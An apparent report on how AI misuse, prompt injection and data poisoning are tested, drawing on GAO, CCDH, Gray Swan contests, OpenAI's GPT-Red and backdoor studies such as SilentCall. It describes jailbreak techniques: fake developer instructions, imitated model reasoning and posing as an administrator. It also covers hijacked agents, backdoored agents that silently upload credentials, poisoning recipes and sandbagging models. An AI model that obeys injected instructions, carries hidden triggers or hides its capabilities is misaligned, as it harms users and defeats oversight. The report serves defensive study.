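GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four platforms produced a feasible plan, each in less than 12 hours, with specific targets and methods. Two gave information on building and setting off a bomb, and two on attacking the grid. The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards every time, and the platforms refused, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques.

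GAO judged the plans "viable" based on its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that one of the experts commanded a fire department's bomb squad in a major metropolitan area. The plans still contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) describes one that put roads in the wrong place and another that overlooked high walls around the target. GAO seems to have meant that a competent attacker could have used the plans, perhaps after visiting the site. Its investigators were professionals, so their success doesn't show that an amateur would have done as well.

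Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, disputed little of what GAO found. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Google said the investigators had used earlier models. SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release. According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO that they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the tests. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, but redacted specific results and model details from the published report to prevent misuse.

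The tests are good evidence that the safeguards on four widely used products could fail against a persistent person using known methods. The results can't be used to rank the products, because GAO ran the exercise only once on each platform, used the bombing scenario on some and the grid scenario on others, and didn't reveal which platform produced which plan.

### Does the chatbot notice a threat?

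GAO's investigators tried to get past the safeguards, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, and the broadcaster CNN made the danger obvious in their prompts. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that CCDH and CNN researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland to test ten chatbots. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues.

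Each conversation had four prompts. Two suggested that the boy was thinking about violence, for example by asking how to make bullies regret what they had done and then about famous school shooters. The other two asked for practical help, such as a map of a particular school and somewhere nearby to buy a gun. The researchers tried each combination twice and collected 720 answers in all, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

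Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time on average and discouraged violence in 12 per cent of cases. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100 per cent of cases and Meta AI in 97 per cent. ChatGPT helped in 61 per cent. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, with Claude refusing in 49 of 72 cases (68 per cent).

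OpenAI called the study's methods "flawed and misleading". Google said that the researchers had tested an older model, and Meta said that it had fixed the problem. Gizmodo also thought the study was limited in scope and statistical rigour. The study's most debatable choice was to count a school's location and the address of a gun shop as help. Both are on any map, so a chatbot that supplies them gives an attacker almost no uplift.

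But the study is more useful as a test of whether a chatbot connects a question with what the user said a minute earlier. A shop assistant who heard a boy talk about school shooters and then ask for a gun would be expected to do more than give directions. A search engine might have given the boy the same address, but it wouldn't have actively encouraged violence, as Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, did in seven cases.

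The two studies therefore test different attackers. A chatbot that checks for signs of anger could do well in CCDH's test and still help a GAO investigator who gives a calm, plausible cover story. Blocking all detailed information about explosives could stop a chatbot from helping GAO's investigators without stopping it from giving a furious teenager directions to a gun shop.

### What could the attacker do without AI?

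To measure uplift, testers need a baseline, which is what the same sort of person could achieve without the model. For the pension fraud, they could ask one group of volunteers to plan the crime with the assistant and another to plan it with a search engine. Fraud investigators would then score the plans without knowing which group had written each one.

GAO acknowledged that the information in its plans wasn't new, but said the platforms had turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim of uplift is plausible, but neither GAO's summary nor the press accounts of the full report describe anyone planning the same attacks without AI, so the comparison seems to be an estimate. GAO could have tested it by giving a second team of investigators the same scenarios, a search engine and 12 hours, and asking the bomb squad commander to judge all the plans together.

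In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a team from Scale, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The tasks were done on a computer ("in silico") and involved knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses ("dual-use"). Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This ratio doesn't show how well either group did, since 21 per cent accuracy is about four times 5 per cent. But the researchers also had scores from experts who had used only the internet on four of the task sets, and the novices with language models beat them on three.

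The models often did better alone than the novices did when using them. The novices must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers, and more experienced users might gain more. Nearly 90 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

Answering questions on a computer is very different from making something. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people spent eight weeks working in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, so the training couldn't account for a difference between the groups. The researchers also blocked email and messaging to prevent participants from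 getting help from friends. They used models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, so the trial measured how much the models could contribute rather than how much help a customer could get from them.

Few people in either group completed the whole sequence of laboratory tasks, and the group that had access to the models did not do significantly better. Knowing what to do may help less when a task also requires manual skill and practice. But the models dated from mid-2025 and newer ones are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with today's models.

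The choice of baseline can determine how much uplift a test finds. A new model may offer a lot of uplift compared with a textbook, but almost none compared with an open-weight model that anyone can already download. A developer that wants to know what its release would change should compare its model with the open-weight one, but a government worried about the total danger also needs the comparison with the textbook. If every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, each release can look harmless while the help available to an attacker keeps growing.

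### Refusing too much

A model can also fail a misuse test by refusing a legitimate request. For example, security staff use port scanners, programs that find open entry points to a network, to see what they need to close, but attackers use the same programs to break in. Oathout and colleagues note that the people who ask AI models for this kind of help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. A model that refuses all such requests leaves defenders worse off, while an attacker can turn to an open-weight model that will answer.

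If malicious requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be legitimate. Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious, and a filter stops 95 per cent of the malicious requests and 2 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 95 malicious ones and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That ratio may be acceptable for preventing help with a biological weapon, but it would not be for questions about port scanners.

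Scale writes about the same topic in four ways to test whether a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A red team could do the same with a company's assistant. It might ask for a talk that warns pensioners about fraud, a list of the signs of a fake letter, a sample fake letter for training bank staff, and finally a fake letter to send to a named pensioner. The assistant fails if it refuses all four requests or fulfils all four.

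Many published scores count only harmful answers, so a chatbot that refused everything would have had a perfect refusal rate in CCDH's study and the lowest possible break rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Testers can prevent this by including ordinary requests and reporting how many the model refused. Harmful and ordinary requests can have the same wording. In CCDH's example, Claude declined to recommend shops selling fixed-blade knives in Dublin, citing earlier questions about revenge, school stabbings and a particular school, but a cook who asked the same question without that history should get an answer.

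## How is input manipulation tested?

Testers give a model altered images that might make it misread a picture, jailbreaks that might make it break its safety rules, and prompt injections that might make it follow a stranger's instructions, then record what it does. These are the main classes of attack. They all work because a model learns its behaviour from examples, and an attacker can look for inputs that those examples did not prepare it for.

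### Altered images

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "dog", and picks the label with the highest score. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the score of a wrong label. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small for a person to see can add up to a large change in the score. A program makes the changes, recalculates and repeats until the classifier gives the wrong label.

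Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple programs of this kind, which needed little computing power, broke defences far more effectively than any person could. Researchers then tried the same approach on language models, with less success. A program can brighten a pixel by a tiny amount, but it can only swap one word for another, and the effect is hard to predict. One well-known method sends a model about 256,000 queries to refine a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

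### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests and suitable responses, but they can't show it every wording. A user who wants a jailbreak looks for a wording that the training missed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the usual methods.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a public contest. In one scenario, an AI shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and contestants tried to make it buy a gun. Some succeeded by typing text that looked like new instructions from the developer. Others imitated the model's reasoning to make it look as if the model had already approved the purchase, or pretended that a new session had begun.

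Prompt injection usually reaches the model through a web page, an email or a file. The US standards agency NIST also calls this "agent hijacking". The instructions can be inside a picture. For example, Wallace and colleagues describe a fake coffee receipt with a malicious web address printed on it. People can see the address, unlike the changes that fool a classifier.

### Instructions and data in one stream

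Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant to summarise a supplier's brochure. The software around the model combines the developer's rules, the employee's request and the brochure into one long text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes every part in the same way, and any part can influence what it writes next. If the brochure contains a sentence telling AI assistants to email the salary list to the supplier, only the markers and the context indicate that nobody in the company wrote it.

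Employees sometimes want the model to follow instructions in a document, so the developer can't train it to ignore them all. For example, an employee might ask it to fill in a form according to the notes on the form's last page. The model has to judge which instructions the employee would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that makes it judge wrongly.

Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the data users enter. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, so defences can only try to add that distinction. It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy",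 meaning a program that outsiders can trick into using powers they lack. The company's assistant, for example, can read the salary list and send email, which the brochure's author cannot do.

Developers train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in a document. But this ranking is learned behaviour and can fail. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and, after further training, less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

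### Setting up a test

*GreyZone* (2026) separates an attack into an objective, a surface and a payload. In an attack on the company's assistant, the objective might be to get the salary list to an outside address. The surface is the brochure, because the supplier controls it, and the payload is the text the testers write in it.

The testers also have to decide what the attacker knows. In the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), contestants controlled one fixed part of one document, email or web page. They could read the whole conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. A real supplier wouldn't know what the employee had asked, so the researchers treat the contestants' success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. The researchers did not test attackers who adjust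 their approach over several exchanges.

The attack also has to stay within the threat model, since anyone who could rewrite the employee's request could make the assistant do almost anything. When OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, it let GPT-Red change one tool result or a few unimportant files, and automatic checks rejected attacks that went further.

The test environment should resemble the agent's normal work. For tests of coding agents, Dziemian and colleagues copied real software projects and used transcripts from real coding sessions. They put the attacks where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in code comments, product reviews or advertisements. The harmful actions were also close to the agent's task. In one scenario, an agent was looking for urgent emails, and the attack tried to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave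 it out of its summary. An employee would be less likely to notice this than an unexpected payment.

### Judging the action as well as the text

An assistant can write "I can't share salary information" after it has already emailed the salary list, or say it has sent the list when it hasn't. Testers therefore need to check the outgoing mail as well as the reply.

In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model to score the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and about half of those also met the criteria for the final reply. Concealment matters because most users read only the final reply. But a company that wants to know how often its data would leak should also count the unconcealed cases, because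 an employee who learns of a leak can't undo it.

Automated attackers often satisfy the judge without achieving anything. One of Nasr and colleagues' programs, meant to make a model say a particular phrase, raised its score by repeating the phrase many times in the input it wrote. In one of OpenAI's tests, a rule forbade the model to use emojis and symbols. The attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checker counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI also rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

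### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a benchmark, here a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. But real attackers can change their methods once they see what the defence blocks, and the developer may have built the defence around the same attacks. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts to beat a particular defence.

Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The attacks all repeated the same cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result and using the best attempts to write new ones. One method was a search in which one language model wrote variations on earlier attempts and another rated how close each had come to succeeding. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model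 on its own successes, and a contest among human attackers. For one defence, they used a calculation like the one for altered images.

These are their results for the search method on Gemini 2.5 Pro in simulated office and travel tasks. The attack columns give the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The adaptive attack had up to 800 tries.

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
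|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |

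PIGuard and MELON look perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard also held up best against the adaptive attack, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and if the agent still takes the same action, MELON attributes that action to the document. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that apply only during the first run.

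Fixed attacks can also make an undefended model look safe. The fixed attack in the table never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. Defences that rely on training did no better. The reported success rate for attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, was 2 per cent, and the adaptive search raised it to 96 per cent.

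The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and didn't limit themselves to a small budget. Their results show that the defences can fail, but not how often an ordinary criminal would get past them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters still stop unsophisticated attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) cites separate work in which adaptive attackers who could see inside the model succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defences tested.

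### Public competitions

Public contests supply many adaptive attackers. Zou and colleagues describe one that ran for a month in spring 2025 on Gray Swan's online platform, the Arena. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their operators' rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Automated judges ruled first, and contestants could appeal to human experts from the UK and US government institutes.

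Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, while attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7 per cent. One category of behaviour had no results for hidden attacks, which makes the overall comparison imperfect. But the gap was even larger for prohibited actions alone (36.8 against 4.2 per cent), so the mix of categories doesn't explain it. A company that tests its assistant only with typed attacks could therefore miss the kind of attack most likely to succeed.

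Dziemian and colleagues' contest, held on the same platform in late 2025, drew 464 people and about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, about 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with about 3.4 per cent in the spring contest. Comparing these two rates can't establish whether models improved, because the later contest used different scenarios and usually required the attack to stay hidden.

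Attacks that worked on the strongest model in the later contest, Claude Opus 4.5, also tended to work on the others. The researchers selected 44 of these attacks and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A red team that practises on a weak model may therefore learn little about a strong one.

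Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 prompt injection contest, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest targeted agents in the software that companies use to run them. The public Arena offers only models with safeguards, but vetted testers who sign confidentiality agreements sometimes attack models without safeguards in private contests. A human contestant must supervise each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

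Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than attacking a chatbot. In the first Arena contest, in September 2024, the best contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne, and clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the strongest models within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work. He thinks a student in a non-technical subject could still become competent fairly quickly, though.

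### People and programs

In 2025 people still seemed to be better attackers than programs. Nasr and colleagues compared their search program with more than 500 people in a contest, using 29 scenarios that both had attacked. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them. But this compares a single run of the program at each scenario with attempts by many people. Only three people attempted all 29. One succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program.

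By July 2026 OpenAI had the opposite result. It gave GPT-Red the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human contestants.

OpenAI had trained GPT-Red by having it attack a group of models that were learning to defend themselves at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for a successful attack, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest runs of this kind. GPT-Red therefore had far more practice than any contestant, much of it against OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as an attacker, did about as well as people when it could write only one attack, and much better when it could first try its attacks on the target.

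GPT-Red also succeeded outside a simulation. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices over a messaging service. After practising on a copy, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded. This is a stronger test than replaying old attacks because GPT-Red could adapt. But GPT-5.6 had been trained on its attacks, so an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

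Automated attackers tend to repeat similar attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods not used in the training. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested.

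The researchers attribute this to programs rewording a trick once they find one. The programs had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and one program could pass by changing capital letters. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 40 difficult tasks. Still, a red team that reports thousands of successful attacks should also report how many techniques those attacks used. The researchers' own program, PIPETTE, earns extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained an attacker against a single defender, and found that using many defenders led to more varied attacks.

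Human testers can also notice opportunities that nobody has described to them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that human testers use judgment to turn context into a strategy, while AI agents need detailed instructions about methods but can work with any interface. For example, a person testing the company's assistant might remember that suppliers send new bank details in January and write the brochure accordingly. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, one person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation. The attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

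Programs are better than people at long, repetitive work. GPT-Red found a secret PIN by narrowing the possibilities over many queries. OpenAI also credits an early version with discovering attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, although human contestants had used similar ones in spring 2025. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. They also gave it less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages.

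Using both human and automated attackers seems sensible while their strengths differ. *Render Before Reading* (2026) did this to test a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. Seven experts spent 144 hours and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. The experts cost about $20,000, or roughly $52 per successful strategy. The researchers also ran automated attacks, and counted a scenario as broken if any human or automated attacker broke it.

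### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A filter has to recognise an attack, and the attacker can keep rewording it. Many of the inputs that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like ordinary office notices. A stricter filter would catch more of these inputs but would also block more genuine notices. A limit on the assistant's permissions, such as a mail program that blocks messages to outsiders, works however persuasive the input is.

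The NCSC therefore advises organisations to control which internal systems an AI component can access and what actions it can trigger, SecurityBrief UK reports. The company could give the assistant access only to the files its current task requires, and block it from sending email while it reads outside material. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for designs that restrict what agents can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling what they do next.

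Some systems do this by making the agent plan before it reads. When the employee asks for a summary of the brochure, the system fixes the steps as opening the file, summarising it and showing her the result. The brochure can't add a step that sends an email. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against filters, prompts and training, but not against limits of this kind.

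However, planning first suits only some tasks. If an employee asks the assistant to read a customer's email and do whatever the customer reasonably requests, the assistant's next step depends on what the email says. Nasr and colleagues note that these designs noticeably reduce what an agent can do.

A red team could test the limits without a clever attack, by replacing the model with a simple program that requests whatever the attacker wants and seeing which requests the rest of the system allows. If the program can't get the salary list out of the company, a deceived model with the same permissions shouldn't be able to either. The testers would still need to attack the real model to learn how often it can be fooled into harmful actions that its permissions allow.

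An assistant's permissions will always allow some harmful actions. An assistant that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, so it can hide a message about a contract deadline that way. An assistant that may only write summaries can still copy a fraudster's account number into one, whether the number came from a brochure or from a poisoned page in the shared folder. The company could have its payment system reject account numbers that don't match its own records, but no permission setting would make the summary accurate.

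## How is data poisoning tested?

Red teams have three practical ways to test for data poisoning. They can poison a copy of a model and measure the effect, trace whether an outsider's material could get into the data, or alter a model and see whether auditors find the change. The choice depends partly on where the attacker gets in.

### Four points of entry

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, most of it copied from the public web. During this stage, called pre-training, an attacker who publishes a web page might get its text into the training data. But the attacker can't ensure that the developer's software will collect the page or that a filter won't discard it.

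Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. They often get these from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. An attacker can also choose all the examples himself by fine-tuning a freely available model, then publish the result for others to download.

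Human feedback is a third way to poison a model. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like those the raters preferred. A dishonest rater could favor harmful answers whenever a request contains a certain word. Souly and colleagues cite earlier researchers who planted backdoors by tampering with such ratings.

Finally, an attacker can alter the documents that a finished system looks up, such as the page of suppliers' bank details in the company's shared folder. This is the easiest kind of poisoning to test because it involves no training. Testers copy the folder, change an account number in the copy, and ask the assistant for the supplier's details in twenty different ways. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that one such attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five malicious documents per targeted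 question. The company can repair the damage by correcting the page, whereas a model that has learned from poisoned data may need retraining.

### Why prompting the finished model is not enough

A tester who never uses a backdoor's trigger sees a normal model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that did ordinary software work but also uploaded the user's login credentials to an outside address once the system date reached 2026. The agents did this in at least 99.6 per cent of requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6 per cent of earlier ones, and at standard settings their replies never mentioned the upload. The larger poisoned models also matched the original's average score on 18 benchmarks. A red team that tested the agents in December 2025 would probably have found nothing wrong, even though they would start stealing credentials in January.

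Testers can guess some triggers and try them with very little effort, for example by changing the date or adding the name of the company that will use the model. But language models typically have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives over 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences, too many for anyone to try.

Testers may not recognise a backdoor when they find one. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model which answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, but nobody objects to it. The post concludes that defenders can't find a good backdoor unless they know what harm they are looking for. That seems too strong, since Microsoft has built a scanner that finds some backdoors without this knowledge, but knowing the specific harm does make the search easier.

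Some poisoned models have no trigger. For example, an attacker might teach a coding model to write insecure programs for everyone. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that methods that search for a trigger do not work on such models. Ordinary testing is more likely to detect the poisoning if someone checks the programs for security holes, because the bad behaviour appears in normal use.

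### Poisoning a copy

In a controlled experiment, researchers train one model on clean data and another on the same data plus poisoned examples. They know the trigger, so they can measure how often it works.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, ran what were then the largest experiments on poisoning pre-training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models got more data, as they do in practice. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish when the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

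One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For the smallest and largest models on their standard amounts of data, that comes to:

| Model | Training data | Poisoned share | In other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 1 token in about 29,000 |
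| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1 token in about 619,000 |

Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, an attacker who needed 250 documents to poison the small model would have needed about 5,400 for the large one. If the number stays roughly constant, adding clean data doesn't protect a model, and a larger collection gives the attacker more places to put the 250 documents.

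The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was more dangerous. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The main experiments used a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not check whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The largest model was small by current standards. The experiments are strong evidence that percentages are the wrong measure for simple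 backdoors, but 250 poisoned documents is not a universal threshold.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pre-training survives later training on clean data. They poisoned only the pre-training data of three models, then used clean data to train each one as an agent that types commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. With 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The figures for the two smaller models were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. Models trained without the poisoned data never produced the command.

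This trigger could occur naturally on the victim's machine, so an attacker would not need to place it there. Ordinary tests didn't reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one.

But 0.1 per cent came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, and the finished agent produced the command for only 1.4 per cent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run. A harmful action can therefore survive the whole of training, but making it work reliably seems to take far more poisoned documents than gibberish does.

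The number of poisoned examples needed varies in fine-tuning too. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of their credential-stealing agent with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. None acquired the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often stole credentials without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch. Chance also mattered near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point had success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent, so a red team that poisons one copy and sees no effect shouldn't conclude that the attack fails.

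### Could an outsider get material into the data?

Controlled training runs start with the poison already in the training set. To test whether an outsider could put it there, a red team follows the data from its source to the model and looks for places where someone could add or change something.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten popular datasets and found that some were only lists of web addresses, so a developer could download different content from what the list's makers had seen. Anyone who bought an expired address on the list could choose what later users of the dataset received. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, at about $60.

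The other weakness was in sources such as Wikipedia, which are copied at intervals. A malicious edit made just before the copy would stay in the dataset even if a volunteer removed it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They proposed copying pages in a random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to undo bad edits. They also supplied code that lets a downloader check whether a file has changed since it was added to the list.

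Most training text comes from the wider web, though, and developers filter it heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of an attacker's text would get through if he posted it as comments on other people's websites. They posted nothing. Instead, they took stored copies of real pages, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the software that developers of open models use to prepare training data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

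- 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments.
- On those pages, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived when the software extracted plain text.
- Of the pages that remained, 5.5 per cent passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, which is feasible with automated posting. Advertisements did not work because their content did not appear in the extracted text. A red team that checked only whether outsiders can put text on other people's pages would have rated the two routes the same.

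The estimate probably overstates somewhat what an attacker could do, because it counts every page with comments as open to him, although some sites require an account and moderators delete spam. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of the false claims they planted survived.

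They then trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models acquired the preference, but clean fine-tuning weakened it, especially in larger models. The smallest kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable. Their attack used a trigger, and clean fine-tuning may be less effective against a behaviour that never appears during fine-tuning. Neither study tested that explanation, and both used small models, so it is unclear which trend would hold for the largest models.

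A company can do the same kind of check on its own data without estimating probabilities. For the shared folder, testers would list every person and program that can add or edit a page, including contractors and any tool that files incoming email automatically. They could then send in a harmless document containing an invented fact, such as a supplier that doesn't exist, and see whether the assistant repeats it. If the company fine-tunes the assistant on employees' ratings, they would also check whether one person with several accounts could outvote everyone else.

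### Can auditors find a planted change?

A blind audit tests the people and methods meant to catch a bad model, rather than the model or its data. One team alters some models, and another has to work out which ones and how.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such an exercise with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging is when a model hides how capable it is. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is the reverse of a usual backdoor, because the trigger switches the bad behaviour off. The other three models were harmless. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

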